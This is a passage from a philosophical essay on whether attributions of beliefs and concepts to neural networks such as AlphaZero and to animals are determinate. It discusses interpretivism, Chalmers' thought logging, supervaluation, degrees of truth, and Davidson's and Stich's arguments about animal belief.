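Several philosophers have recently applied this view to language models. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, use three criteria to decide whether attitudes such as beliefs and desires explain a system's behaviour well. The explanation's predictions should be accurate, cover a wide range of circumstances, and be easy to derive. In their example, someone tells a model that Lu is a professor of French history, and the model then says that Lu does research, teaches students and reads French. The training data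 and the model's weights could in principle explain this, but it is much easier to predict what the model will say by supposing that it believes Lu is a French history professor.

Lederman and Mahowald also argue that some behaviour of language models is hard to explain in any other way. They asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure and describe that person under an invented name. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who helped to lead the French Revolution and was executed after the Reign of Terror. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but it cannot have inherited this reference from the training data if nobody had ever used it for him. On a standard theory, whoever introduces a new name must intend to refer to someone with it. If the model has intentions, this would explain how the name refers to Robespierre. Lederman and Mahowald count the example as only some evidence that it does have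 them, and they have some sympathy with the alternative that the invented name does not refer to anyone. Chess networks do not invent names, so for them the interpretivist has to rely on the argument from prediction.

A common objection is that this view makes beliefs and desires too easy to have. If prediction is all that matters, an apple falls because it wants to reach the ground. Lederman and Mahowald reply that this explanation fails their second criterion, because we cannot say when the apple wants to fall except by watching it fall. They also discuss ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that produced its replies from simple rules. A person might talk to it for an hour and be convinced that it has beliefs, but the rules predict its replies, including its mistakes, better than those supposed beliefs do. On their view, the person would be wrong even if nobody ever discovered how ELIZA worked.

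These answers are fair, but they do not deal with a machine that Ned Block imagined in 1981. It stores a sensible reply to every possible conversation up to a certain length and looks up what to say. Its behaviour could be as varied as a person's, and nobody could predict it by reading through the enormous table of replies. By the three criteria, this machine seems to have beliefs, although all the intelligence in its replies belongs to the programmers who wrote them. An interpretivist can accept this result or, like Lewis, take the system's internal workings into account. The second option seems better to most people, but then behaviour alone no longer determines what a system believes.

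### Thought logging

David Chalmers takes a system's internal workings into account from the start. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025), he argues that researchers need to find a system's attitudes to whole propositions, as well as its concepts. A system in which the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active might be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans", and it might treat either as a goal, a belief or a supposition. He proposes a "thought logging" system that would use computational facts about a network and relevant facts about its environment to keep a running list of the network's attitudes. For a chess program, the log might record a goal of winning, then a judgement, with a probability of 0.8, that moving the queen to f8 will win, and then the goal of making that move.

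This applies Lewis's project of interpreting a person, Karl, to a network. Lewis knew that nobody could have all the physical facts about a person, but researchers can have nearly all the computational facts about a network. Chalmers does not require the network to have a mind. He says that even a thermostat has a goal in a generalised sense, and he allows contents to be more like maps than sentences, so a log could cover non-linguistic systems.

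Chalmers says that theories of content based on how a state is used often leave many indeterminacies, while theories based on the information it carries do less well with abstract concepts such as *democracy*, and so philosophers increasingly combine the two. He then considers whether existing methods could produce a thought log, and finds that none of them is close:

- **Causal tracing** looks for the activations that matter most to an output. Researchers used it to find where a model stores the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, and then edited the model so that it advised visitors to fly to Rome. But when someone began a sentence with "Rome has a tower called", the edited model did not mention the Eiffel Tower. The method relies almost entirely on use and tests one fact at a time.
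- **Probes** rely on information, although interventions can check the result. A probe can read from an Othello-playing network whether there is a black tile on a given square. But each proposition needs a separate probe with its own labels, and it is not clear how to extend the method to goals.
- **Sparse autoencoders** re-describe a network's activations using a very large number of units, only a few of which are active at once. One study of a language model used 34 million units, with around 100 active at a time, and just under half seemed to be interpretable. The method can turn up concepts that nobody was looking for. But it finds concepts more readily than propositions, and other bridges can activate the unit for the Golden Gate Bridge.
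- **Chains of thought**, the reasoning that some language models write out before they answer, already consist of sentences. However, they often give a false account of why the model answered as it did, and leave out much of what happens inside it.

These are mostly practical problems, and Chalmers expects the programme to take decades. Quine's arguments raise the question of whether even a perfect method would have anything definite to record.

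### Whether a thought log has correct entries

*Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?*, a 2026 conference abstract, argues that there might be no unique sequence of beliefs and desires for a log of an AI system's attitudes to recover. Interpretivism holds that a system's attitudes are whatever the best interpretation assigns to it. If several incompatible interpretations satisfy every constraint equally well, the log's entries would depend on choices the interpreter had already made. The abstract concludes that we must either give up interpretivism or find constraints strict enough to leave only one interpretation.

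Suppose, for example, that a chess network can set a trap or make a quiet move. One interpreter says that the network gives a probability of 0.8 to the opponent missing the trap, and that it values the trap at 1 if the opponent misses it and −2 if the opponent sees it. The expected value of the trap is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−2) = 0.4. The quiet move is worth 0 either way, so the network sets the trap. A second interpreter says that the probability is 0.5 and the values are 1.6 and −0.8. The expected value is again 0.4, since 0.5 × 1.6 + 0.5 × (−0.8) = 0.4. If the second interpreter rescales the values of all the other moves in the same way, the two will agree about every choice the network makes between these moves, even though one log will record a probability of 0.8 and the other 0.5.

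Facts other than the network's choices can decide between the two interpretations. The second implies that the network gives four times as much weight to what happens when its opponent overlooks the trap as to what happens when the opponent sees it. If training rewarded only the result of the game, there is no reason to think the network does this. Researchers might also find a state inside the network that tracks how often opponents miss such traps. Chalmers allows both kinds of evidence, and he treats interpretivism as only one of several theories of content, so the abstract's argument does not refute his proposal. It does show that a log based on behaviour alone could attribute probabilities to the network when there is no fact about which ones it assigns.

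Proxy functions are different, because no fact about training or mechanisms will separate "e4 is occupied" from "d4 is the mirror image of an occupied square". But it is not obvious that these should count as different entries in the log. Some philosophers take a proposition to be the set of possible situations in which it is true. Both sentences are true in exactly the same chess positions, so on this account they express one proposition, and the log is the same whichever we write down. They express different propositions only if a proposition is built out of concepts, as a sentence is built out of words. Davidson's comparison with Fahrenheit and Celsius fits this case well, but it does not fit the two probabilities, because they give different answers to a researcher who wants to know how confident the network is.

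### Natural properties

Lewis later proposed a constraint that would rule out most proxy interpretations. In articles from 1983 and 1984, he argued that some properties are more natural than others. Things that share a natural property really resemble each other, whereas things that are either green or ball-shaped may have nothing in common. The most natural properties are those of fundamental physics, such as mass and charge, and other properties are less natural the longer their definitions in these terms. Lewis held that more natural properties are more eligible to be what our words and thoughts are about, so when two interpretations fit a speaker's behaviour equally well, the better one assigns the more natural properties.

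Hilary Putnam had used an argument much like Quine's to show that nothing fixes what our words refer to, and he held that any proposed constraint could itself be reinterpreted. If we add "words refer to natural properties" to our theory, for example, someone can reinterpret that sentence, including the word "natural". Lewis answered that this misunderstands the constraint, which concerns whether the properties an interpretation assigns are in fact natural, not whether a sentence about naturalness comes out true on that interpretation.

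For the ball-seeking robot, the constraint excludes contents such as *green for as long as the robot exists and blue afterwards*, which nothing in the robot's lifetime could distinguish from *green*. It also counts against *green or ball-shaped*. The choice between *green* and *ball-shaped* is harder. Many mixtures of light look the same shade of green to a camera, so a physical definition of *green* would be long, while a ball is a solid whose surface points are all equally far from its centre. This suggests *ball-shaped* is the more natural property. Yet if the robot would also approach green cubes and ignore red balls, *green* clearly fits its behaviour better. Lewis thought an interpretation has to balance naturalness against fit, but he gave no formula for doing so.

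It is even less clear what the constraint implies for AlphaZero. The number of attacked squares around a king has a much shorter definition than Stockfish's king safety score, so it may be more natural. But a strong player needs to consider more than the number of attacked squares, and a network that has learned to win may well track something more complicated. A short definition in terms of physics seems a poor guide to what matters in chess. If we instead measure naturalness by the length of a definition in chess terms, we need a reason to think that our chess terms are the right ones for a network that never learned them.

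## The view that a coarse label is true of a range of contents

Suppose that causes, training and naturalness leave several contents tied for the ball-seeking robot's state *s*. Some philosophers of language hold that a statement is still true if it would be true whichever of the tied contents *s* had. On this view, the tie alone does not make "the robot has the concept of its target" false, or mean that nobody is entitled to say it.

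### Newton's "mass"

Hartry Field worked out a version of this idea in *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference* (1973). His example was the word "mass" as Newton used it. The theory of relativity has two quantities that resemble what Newton had in mind. Proper mass, *m*, is the same at every speed, while relativistic mass, *M*, increases with speed. Petkov, in *On Relativistic Mass*, discusses a letter in which Einstein gives the relation between them, where *v* is the body's speed and *c* is the speed of light:

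*M* = *m* / √(1 − *v*²/*c*²)

For an airliner, proper mass and relativistic mass differ by less than one part in a trillion, so Newton could not have measured the difference. At 60% of the speed of light, √(1 − v²/c²) is 0.8, so a body with a proper mass of 1 kg has a relativistic mass of 1.25 kg.

Neither proper mass nor relativistic mass satisfies every Newtonian claim about mass. In Newtonian physics, a body's mass does not depend on its speed, which is true only of proper mass. A body's momentum also equals its mass times its velocity, which is true only of relativistic mass, since the momentum of the fast body is 1.25 kg times its velocity.

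It would be arbitrary to say that Newton meant one of the two. But if his word referred to nothing, then no Newtonian ever said anything true about mass, which is hard to believe. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Field concluded that the word partially refers to both. He therefore counts a sentence containing the word as true if it is true on both readings, false if it is false on both, and otherwise neither.

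Newton was right that, of two bodies moving at the same speed, the one with more mass has more momentum, because this is true of both rest mass and relativistic mass. "Mass does not depend on speed" and "momentum is mass times velocity" are each neither true nor false, because the first is true only of rest mass and the second only of relativistic mass. But someone who asserts both claims together says something false, because neither quantity makes both true.

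Thomas Kuhn took a more radical view. In a passage that *Meaning spaces* quotes, he denied that the laws physicists derive from relativity for slow bodies are Newton's laws. Field's rule allows a historian to say both that Newton knew a great deal about mass and that he conflated two quantities which later physicists separated.

Field returned to the subject in *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle*, where he discussed the phrase "heavier than" as people used it before Newton. They did not distinguish mass from weight, which go together on the surface of the earth. An object on the moon can have more mass than an object on earth and still weigh less. Field thinks there is no fact about whether the object on the moon is "heavier" in the old sense, although an object with both more mass and more weight definitely would be. Colour and shape always went together in the robot's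 training, as mass and weight do on the surface of the earth.

### Truth on every way of making a word precise

Fine (1975), in *Vagueness, Truth and Logic*, applied a similar rule to vague words. He invented a word, "nice", that applies to every number above 15 and to no number below 13. Nothing has been said about 13, 14 and 15. We could complete the meaning in several ways, for example by deciding that 14 is nice and 13 is not. A completion is admissible if it respects everything that the existing meaning settles, including logical connections between words. Philosophers call this approach supervaluation, and it uses three verdicts:

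- A sentence is determinately true if it is true on every admissible way of making it precise.
- It is determinately false if it is false on every admissible way.
- It is indeterminate if it is true on some and false on others.

According to David Lewis, there are several admissible ways to make a vague term precise because people have never bothered to choose between them. For example, the Australian outback has no official border because nobody needed one. Lewis called this semantic indecision. In an earlier version of the idea, quoted in Varzi's *Supervaluationism and Its Logics* (2007), our conventions limit us to a cluster of similar languages without selecting one.

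The same definitions work for the robot if we treat each candidate content as one way of making *s* precise. In the table, "*s* applies to an item" means that the item has the property *s* represents, so it would be correct for *s* to be active there.

| Sentence | Green | Ball-shaped | Green and ball-shaped | Green or ball-shaped | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *s* applies to a green ball | true | true | true | true | determinately true |
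| *s* applies to a red cube | false | false | false | false | determinately false |
| *s* applies to a green cube | true | false | false | true | indeterminate |
| *s* applies to a green cube, or it does not | true | true | true | true | determinately true |

The last row may look odd, because neither half of the sentence is determinately true. Fine compares the sentence to an ambiguous one. Suppose John has gone fishing. "John went to the bank" is true if "bank" means the side of a river and false if it means a place that keeps money. "John went to the bank or he did not" is true on both meanings, though a different half makes it true on each.

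Williamson, who holds that vague words have sharp boundaries nobody can know, relies on an argument that seems to make this row a problem for the view. Either *s* applies to a green cube or it does not. If it does, it determinately does, and if it does not, it determinately does not. So there is a determinate fact either way. A supervaluationist accepts the first step but not the second. On the candidate *green*, *s* applies to a green cube, but it does not determinately apply, because on two other candidates it does not apply. So "if it does, it determinately does" is not true on every candidate.

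Field also finds Williamson's conclusion incredible. There are facts about the details of the inside of a black hole, even though we may never be able to check some of them. Whether a moderately wealthy man is "rich" seems to him a different kind of question, and he thinks scientists need to distinguish the two.

*Vague So Untrue* defends a stricter view, on which vague sentences are not true. Someone who accepts this view could still use the table to decide which statements about the robot are safe to rely on, but would not call any of them true.

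### What the coarse label itself claims

The table concerns what *s* applies to. The view's implications for the original attribution, that the robot has the concept of its target, are less obvious. "*s* represents *green*" is true on only one of the four candidates, so it is indeterminate, as are the corresponding claims about the other three. The coarse label would also be indeterminate if it were a loose way of naming one exact content.

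The coarse label is determinately true if it makes only the weak claim that *s* represents some property that separated targets from distractors in training, because every candidate property did so. This claim can be true even if there is no particular property that *s* determinately represents. Fine makes a similar point about baldness. On every precise version of "bald", baldness ends at some number of hairs, so it is true that there is such a number. But the number differs from version to version, and no number is determinately the right one.

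A researcher may not have decided exactly what she means by "king safety", even if the network's state has an exact content. Suppose that a state in AlphaZero represents exactly the number of attacked squares around the king. Then "this state represents king safety" is true if "king safety" means that number, and false if it means Stockfish's score. The researcher can solve this problem by defining her term. Defining "green" more carefully would not help with the robot, because what *s* represents is itself indeterminate.

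The label is harder to defend if the word's meaning and the state's content are both indeterminate. Suppose the word could mean A or B, and the state could represent A or B. The attribution is true in only two of the four combinations, those where the two match.

Field describes a case in which a sentence is determinately true although two of its terms are indeterminate, because the terms are linked. Mathematicians write *i* for one of the two square roots of −1 and −*i* for the other. The two roots have the same structure, so nothing determines which of them "*i*" names. But "'*i*' refers to *i*" is determinately true. English speakers accept every sentence of this form, so any admissible reading that changes what "*i*" names also changes what "refers" relates it to. Field then uses Robert Brandom's example of an imaginary community that calls the two roots "/" and "\\". Nothing links their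 symbols to ours, so there is no fact about whether "/" refers to *i*.

A state in AlphaZero is like the foreign symbol, because the meaning of "king safety" does not depend on the network. If the state's content and the meaning of "king safety" are both unsettled, the attribution is determinately true only in the weak sense that the state represents one of the quantities "king safety" could mean.

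Papineau (1996), in *Theory-Dependent Terms*, argues that imprecise definitions in science usually still fix what a term refers to, and need refining only when they don't. For instance, if researchers found the same state in AlphaZero whether they used Stockfish's score or the count of attacked squares, they could report its location without first choosing between the two measures.

### "Some state of the network does this work"

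Researchers can also be unspecific about the vehicle, and this requires no special theory of truth. The philosopher Frank Ramsey suggested that a scientific theory could do without its names for theoretical entities by saying "there is something that…" instead. Lewis built on this suggestion in *How to Define Theoretical Terms*. Applied to the robot, it gives the following Ramsey sentence:

The network has some state *x* that is active when a target is in view and whose activity makes the robot approach.

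This sentence does not mention *s* or specify a location in the network. It is true whether only one state serves as the concept or a second state in a later layer does too. It is no more indeterminate than "someone on this train has a cold" when three passengers have one. But if a state in the third layer and another in the fifth are equally good candidates for the concept, "The robot's concept of its target is in the third layer" is true if we choose the first state and false if we choose the second.

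A Ramsey sentence can also be false. For example, no single state of Dennett's chess program represented the aim of getting its queen out early, so the Ramsey sentence for that aim is false, even if the designer's remark about the program is true.

Each of the four contents in the table is a complete answer to the question of what *s* represents and excludes the others, whereas two states can both play the role described by the Ramsey sentence at the same time. The evidence also differs, because researchers can support the Ramsey sentence by switching off one state after another until the robot stops approaching green balls, but this test cannot distinguish between the four contents.

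Supervaluation is still useful for vehicles when the choices differ only slightly. A cat is always shedding hairs, so many slightly different collections of matter could count as the cat. Smith and Brogaard point out that "there is just one cat in your office" is true whichever collection we choose. Directions in activation space raise the same difficulty, because rotating a direction by a tiny angle gives another that works about as well. "The network has one direction for green" can be true on every admissible choice, although nothing selects one exact direction.

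### Degrees of truth

Another option is to say that "*s* applies to the green cube" is partly true. In *Vagueness in Predicates and Objects*, Bennett and Gomez Alvarez (2023) report that computer scientists mostly model vagueness with fuzzy logic, in which an item belongs to a category to some degree between 0 and 1. In the usual version, "P and Q" is as true as the less true of P and Q, "P or Q" is as true as the truer of the two, and the degree of truth of "not P" is 1 minus that of P.

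Fine argued that no such rules can be right. Suppose a blob is on the border between pink and red, and is also a borderline case of "small". "Pink", "red" and "small" are each true of it to degree 0.5, so "the blob is pink and small" and "the blob is pink and red" both get 0.5. But nothing can be pink and red all over, so the second sentence should be false. The rules also give only 0.5 to "*s* applies to a green cube, or it does not". Smith (2017), in *Undead argument*, maintains that defenders of fuzzy logic have rebutted this objection several times but that people keep repeating it.

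A degree theory can avoid the objection by giving each candidate a weight and adding up the weights of the candidates on which a sentence is true. If each of the four has a weight of 0.25, "*s* applies to a green cube" gets 0.5, and "it applies to a green cube or it does not" gets 1. "*s* applies to a green cube and to a red ball" is true only on *green or ball-shaped*, so it gets 0.25. On supervaluationism, this sentence and the first are both simply indeterminate, so the weights seem more informative.

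It is hard to say where the weights on the candidate contents come from. If the robot approaches green cubes on 70 trials out of 100, that figure describes its behaviour, and noise in its camera could produce the same result. Engineers could retrain the network 100 times from different starting weights and count how many copies respond to colour, but this would measure a tendency of the training method, which is compatible with each copy having a definite content. They could instead measure how strongly colour and shape each affect *s*. This would at least be a measurement of the right network, but a theory of content would have to explain why twice the influence should mean twice the weight. The weights might also express how confident the researcher is in each candidate, but then they describe her uncertainty about which content is right, and she is assuming that one of them is.

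Equal weights are not neutral either, because the value then depends on which candidates we list. *Not red* matches *green* on all four items. If we add it as a fifth candidate and weight all five equally, the value for the green cube rises from 0.5 to 0.6, although nothing about the robot has changed. Adding it does not change the verdicts in the supervaluationist's table.

### Blurred pictures and pictures of fog

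The physicist Erwin Schrödinger contrasted an out-of-focus photograph with a sharp photograph of fog. If nothing settles whether *s* represents *green* or *ball-shaped*, then *s* is like the out-of-focus photograph. A state that represented an object precisely as a borderline case of green would be more like the sharp one.

Philosophers draw the same contrast for words. Eklund (2008), in *Deconstructing Ontological Vagueness*, separates the claim that nothing settles which object a name refers to from the claim that the name refers to an object which is itself indeterminate. A representation can involve both kinds of indeterminacy at once. In an example from Bennett and Gomez Alvarez, a slightly moist valley runs between two arid areas, and people disagree about whether there is one desert or two. Even where they agree that there is a desert, its edge may be unclear. Similarly, the content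 of *s* might be unsettled between *green* and *ball-shaped*, while *green* itself has borderline shades.

Schwarz, in *Indeterminacy of representation and representation of indeterminacy*, thinks that an unsettled representation is a distinct kind of representation. Our use of words fits many precise languages equally well, but he denies that we speak one of them and that it is merely unsettled which one. "Mount Everest has sharp boundaries" would be true in any precise language but is false in English. He prefers to say that a word's meaning is something like the whole set of precise meanings that fit its use. He thinks supervaluation forces sharp truth conditions onto a language that doesn't have them.

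This objection also applies to the robot. The sentence "*s* represents exactly one of these four properties" is true on each of the four candidates, so a supervaluationist has to call it determinately true. If Schwarz is right, the sentence is false, because the content of *s* is the set of all four. Schwarz and the supervaluationist can still agree about the green ball and the red cube. Schwarz also thinks it is a mistake to replace a set of equally good probability assignments with their average, and the weighted degree theory does something similar with contents.

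Graded output does not reveal either kind of indeterminacy. In the main experiment of *Finding Fuzziness in Neural Network Models of Language Processing*, a language model took a sentence giving a temperature as input and estimated the probability that various descriptions followed from it. For a living room at 70 degrees, with no unit given, "cool" scored 0.928, "warm" 0.902 and "hot" 0.713. Across all temperatures, squaring the scores for "warm" gave roughly the scores for "hot", much as fuzzy logic squares the degree of membership in "warm" to get "very warm". But the model's scores are probabilities, not degrees of membership. Among other explanations, the 0.713 may reflect uncertainty about what the people who labelled the training examples would say, or it may reflect a representation of the room as fairly hot.

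A mercury thermometer's reading is graded, but if the thermometer represents anything, it represents something quite exact. Conversely, *s* could be fully active for every green ball and inactive for every red cube, and it could still be indeterminate whether *s* represents *green* or *ball-shaped*. How a network uses the state would be better evidence that it represents something as borderline. If the robot drove straight to green balls, ignored blue ones, and stopped to examine turquoise ones from several sides, some part of it might represent turquoise as a doubtful case, although the robot might only be uncertain about the ball's colour.

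### Who decides which contents are admissible

All these verdicts depend on a list of admissible contents. Varzi calls it notoriously difficult to say what makes a precise version of a word admissible. The way speakers use a word at least limits which versions are admissible, but no speakers use AlphaZero's states. If researchers may choose the list, they can get almost any verdict. For example, a researcher can make it determinately false that *s* applies to a red ball by leaving out *ball-shaped* and *green or ball-shaped*.

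A better list would contain every content that ties for first place under the correct theory of content. Supervaluation is then a way to handle ties, and its only rival is the claim that there are no ties. If content depends on what produces a state, and the camera passes only colour to *s*, then *ball-shaped* is not on the list. If content depends only on the rewards in training, all four candidates are on the list.

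So an admissible content has to fit all the facts that determine content, not just those a researcher has discovered. One undiscovered fact may be how *s* would respond to a green cube. A sentence that is true on all four candidates will still be true if further facts rule out two of them. But a sentence that looks indeterminate on the present list may turn out to be determinately true or false, in which case the researcher was only ignorant of the facts that settle it. Provided the list includes every admissible content, it is therefore much safer to judge that a sentence is determinately true than that it is indeterminate.

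On this view, researchers can also sometimes ignore disputes between theories of content. The frog's state applies to a live fly whether it means *fly*, *food* or *small dark moving thing*, so researchers need to settle the dispute between Neander and Millikan only if they want to know whether the frog is wrong about a lead pellet.

Jerry Fodor and Ernie Lepore doubted that one could learn about a vague language by examining precise ones, because those are different languages. Someone could similarly doubt that one could learn about *s* by examining contents it does not determinately have. Varzi collects several replies, including Fine's view that the ways a word could become precise are already part of its meaning. Engineers could make *s* more precise by adding green cubes to the training and rewarding the robot for approaching them, but enough training could also make *s* respond to red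 cubes. To use Fine's reply, one has to say which further training would sharpen the existing content and which would replace it, and the network had no intention that could settle this.

It may be vague which candidates belong on the list, as Fine accepts. Suppose that every ball in training was smaller than a football, and that it is unclear whether *green and smaller than a football* is admissible. "*s* applies to a large green ball" is true on the original four candidates and false on this one, so it is unclear whether the sentence is determinately true or indeterminate. The corresponding sentence about an ordinary green ball from the training set is still determinately true, because it is true on the doubtful candidate as well. The problem arises only for cases some way outside the training set. Fine later proposed a different account, on which vagueness concerns a whole range of cases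 and not any single one.

A more practical worry is that researchers could protect any attribution by adding candidates. Extra candidates cannot make a sentence such as "*s* applies to a green cube" determinately true, because the sentence has to be true on all of them. They can only turn a determinate verdict into an indeterminate one, so a researcher could use them to avoid admitting that her claim was false. But the weak reading of the coarse label, "*s* represents one of the properties on this list", becomes easier to satisfy with every property she adds.

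The robot's label would still be wrong if *s* consistently ignored green balls or responded to red cubes. But no response to the green cube and the red ball could refute it, because each of the four possible combinations of responses matches one of the candidate contents.

"King safety" has far more possible definitions than the robot's table has candidates. If a network's state fits Stockfish's score badly, a researcher can try the number of attacked squares, then the condition of the pawn shelter, then a combination of the two, until something fits. To make the attribution testable, she has to write down which definitions would count before seeing the results.

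## The view that such claims say nothing about systems without language

The candidate contents for the robot's state *s* are all English descriptions, such as *green* and *ball-shaped*. A sceptic doubts that any of them is a real candidate. On this view, nothing in a creature or machine without language could make its states match the distinctions we draw with English words, so a coarse label doesn't describe what the system represents, even roughly. Philosophers have mostly debated this about animals, usually with a dog as the example.

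### Malcolm's dog

Gozzano (2007), in *The Beliefs of Mute Animals*, retells Norman Malcolm's story of a dog chasing a cat towards an oak tree. At the last moment the cat swerves and runs up a nearby maple, but the dog does not see this and barks up at the oak. Malcolm held that we can say the dog thinks the cat is in the tree, but not that it has the thought "the cat is in the tree". A thought in this second sense occurs to a person, who could then express it in words. Thinking that the cat is in the tree requires less, and the dog's barking is good evidence of it.

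It is still hard to say exactly what the dog thinks. Hutto (2013), in *Why believe in contentless beliefs?*, asks what we should say if the dog had chased a squirrel and behaved in the same way. He sees no principled way to choose among saying that it thinks a squirrel is in the tree, that it mistakes the squirrel for a cat, or that it thinks only that something chaseable is up there.

### Different descriptions of the same thing

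Donald Davidson argued that only creatures with language have beliefs. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Minds* distinguishes three arguments in his work. The first concerns the words we use to report a belief:

1. A belief report can change from true to false if we replace a description in it with another description of the same thing. Benjamin Franklin was the first postmaster general of the United States, but Sam may believe that Franklin invented bifocals without believing that the first postmaster general did.
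2. A report that aims to capture how someone thinks must therefore use descriptions that fit the believer's own way of thinking.
3. Many descriptions fit the dog's behaviour equally well. We could say that it thinks the cat is up the tree, or that it thinks something small and furry has climbed the tallest thing in the yard.
4. Only speech could give us adequate evidence for choosing between them.

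Davidson concluded that we are not justified in making such reports about animals. Some critics accused him of assuming that whatever we cannot verify does not exist, but he denied this. He meant the argument to weaken our confidence in the reports, and it does not show that dogs have no thoughts.

David Armstrong replied in 1973 that we can report what a belief is about without claiming to know how the believer thinks of it. When we say that a dog believes its master is at the door, we mean that it has one concept that picks out the man we call its master, another that picks out the door, and a third that applies to roughly the same pairs of things as our word "at". Armstrong thought that discovering the dog's own concepts might take generations of research.

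Stich (1979), in *Do Animals Have Beliefs?*, objected that no English belief report works like this. Suppose Jones believes that the head of his department will audit his class. Suppose also that the people who will audit it happen to be exactly those who have seen a giant panda born in captivity. It does not follow that Jones believes the head of his department has seen a panda born in captivity. Stich conceded that the problem was superficial, since Armstrong could invent a verb, "believes\*", that behaves as he wants.

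Armstrong's reply also suits many claims about networks. A researcher could say that a state represents check without claiming that the network thinks of check as a chess player does. But the reply is less useful for *s*. It lets us ignore the difference between two ways of picking out the same things, such as green things, but *green* and *ball-shaped* apply to different things.

Other philosophers, including Colin Allen, Marc Bekoff and José Bermúdez, reject the fourth premise. They think experiments on what an animal can tell apart could favour one description over another, provided we stipulate a meaning for our words that attributes no more than the evidence supports. The grey parrot Alex, for example, could classify the same object by its colour, shape and material. This is good evidence that he distinguished those properties, and he did not need a full human concept of wood to do it.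 Glock (2000), in *Animals, thoughts and concepts*, similarly holds that animals can have simple thoughts, but he thinks reports of them remain incongruous because our words have connections to other concepts that go beyond anything in the animal's behaviour.

### Beliefs come in networks

Davidson's second argument also applies to Armstrong's looser reports. Its first premise is that a belief is about something only because of its place among many other beliefs. To have a belief about a cat, the dog would need many true beliefs about cats and related things, such as that cats are solid objects, are living animals and can move about. The second premise is that we could not have adequate grounds for attributing such general beliefs to a creature that cannot speak. It follows that we are not entitled to say even that the dog's belief is about a cat, rather than the surface of a cat or a stage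 in a cat's history.

Davidson illustrated the first premise with people who supposedly believed that the earth was flat. We think of the earth partly as one of several large, cool bodies that circle a hot star. Davidson asked whether we can be certain that someone who believed none of this was thinking about the earth at all.

Jerry Fodor and Ernie Lepore thought this view led to an absurd result. No two people share all their background beliefs, so it would seem that no two people ever have beliefs about the same thing. The objection is not quite fair to Davidson, who required a large stock of beliefs but no fixed list. Two people could each know enough about cats to have beliefs about them while disagreeing about much else. But he still faces the problem of how many beliefs are enough. If there is no sharp boundary, a dog that knows a little about cats might have something close to a belief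 about them.

### Whether belief requires the concept of belief

Davidson relied most on his third argument. Roskies (2015), in *Davidson on Believers*, reconstructs it in three premises:

1. Anything that has attitudes such as hopes, fears and desires also has beliefs.
2. Anything that has beliefs has the concept of belief.
3. Anything that has the concept of belief has language.

The argument is valid, but Roskies thinks its appeal depends on using "the concept of belief" in different senses. In a demanding sense, someone has the concept only if she understands that another person can have a false belief. On the usual view, children pass tests of this understanding at about age four. Two- and three-year-olds plainly have beliefs and can talk about them, so the second premise would be false. Some experiments suggest that infants understand false belief before they can talk. If they do, the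 third premise is false instead.

In a weaker sense, having the concept of belief only requires grasping that the world can differ from how one takes it to be. Davidson himself connected the concept with surprise, which he thought required someone to recognise that one of their beliefs was false. But infants seem capable of surprise. In one experiment, Karen Wynn showed five-month-old infants a toy, put it behind a screen, and then added a second toy. When she lowered the screen, the infants looked longer if there was only one toy than if there were two. Monkeys and other primates also look longer at unexpected results. So the third premise is also false on this reading.

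Roskies also considers a sense between these two, in which a creature has the concept if it can attribute mental states to others. Low-ranking primates approach food that a dominant male cannot see, which suggests they keep track of what he sees. It is less clear whether they attribute beliefs to him. Roskies concedes that the evidence here is weaker, but points out that Davidson gave no reason why a believer would need this ability.

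The second premise is most plausible in the weak sense and the third in the demanding sense, but the argument works only if both use the same sense. This is a serious objection. Davidson could reply that the infants' longer looking shows only that what they saw did not match what they expected, which is not the same as recognising that they were wrong. His reply would have some force for machines. In training, a program compares AlphaZero's predictions with the results of its games, and few people would say that AlphaZero is surprised or has the concept of belief. It is less clear why a creature would need to recognise its own mistakes to have beliefs.

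### Fido's bone

Stich's argument does not depend on the concept of belief. He imagined a dog, Fido, who sees his master bury a meaty bone in the yard and starts to dig there. We would naturally explain this by saying that Fido believes there is a bone there and wants it. Stich thought this kind of explanation was about as reasonable for dogs as for people. But Fido doesn't seem to have the concept of a bone. He knows nothing about what bones do in a body, would take no interest in the collar bone of a blue whale, and could not understand the difference between a real bone and a good plastic imitation covered in flavoured soy.

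Armstrong would say that we need to study Fido more closely. Stich therefore imagined that psychologists, after years of research, had a complete list of the shapes, textures and chemical properties that make Fido treat something as a bone. Even that list would not give us a sentence that expresses Fido's belief. "There is a bone in front of me" would imply that he knows more about bones than he does, and a sentence built from the list would imply that he knows geometry and organic chemistry. Stich concluded that we can say what someone believes only if that person's other beliefs are broadly similar to ours. If no sentence of ours fits Fido's state, there may be no fact about what he believes, even though the state guides his digging much as a belief would.

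This does not imply that Fido has no beliefs. Scientists in the distant future may hold theories that we could not express, and it would be perverse to say that they believe nothing. But a belief without expressible content is also peculiar, since it is hard to say when it would be true. Stich thought that the ordinary idea of belief combines a role in producing behaviour with a content that we can put into words, and does not settle what to say when something has only the role. He concluded that the question of whether animals have beliefs has no answer. He expected the same problem with "automata", machines whose states work together like beliefs but differ greatly from ours.

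One response is that a content need not match any sentence. *Thoughts Animals Can Think* (2001) argues for describing animals' beliefs with theories on which contents are not linguistic, such as Robert Stalnaker's, which uses possible situations. On such a theory, Fido's belief could be the set of situations in which something of the right kind is buried in the yard. This avoids attributing beliefs about chemistry to him, but we still have to decide which situations belong in the set. If it includes every situation that would make Fido dig, he is never wrong about a plastic bone, and the disjunction problem returns.

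Hutto thinks it is a mistake to look for a content. On his view, the most basic beliefs are directed at things in the world but do not represent them in a way that could be true or false, and only language makes beliefs that do so possible. Malcolm's dog could then have a belief directed at the tree and the animal it chased, with no further question of whether it thought of a cat or of something chaseable. If *s* is like this, it is directed at the balls the robot approaches but has none of the four contents in the table.

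### Belief as a matter of degree

Starzak and Newen, in *How to ascribe beliefs to animals*, object that Stich's standard would also rule out many reports of human beliefs. In an example they borrow from the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, a boy called Davy comes home crying after his first day at school. His mother says that he thinks Ms Sanchez is too strict. Davy does not know the teacher's name, but the report still explains why he is crying. We also explain what people did 2,000 years ago by their beliefs, although they lacked much of our background knowledge. Stich asked only for broad similarity, but Starzak and Newen argue that how much similarity we need depends on what we are trying to explain.

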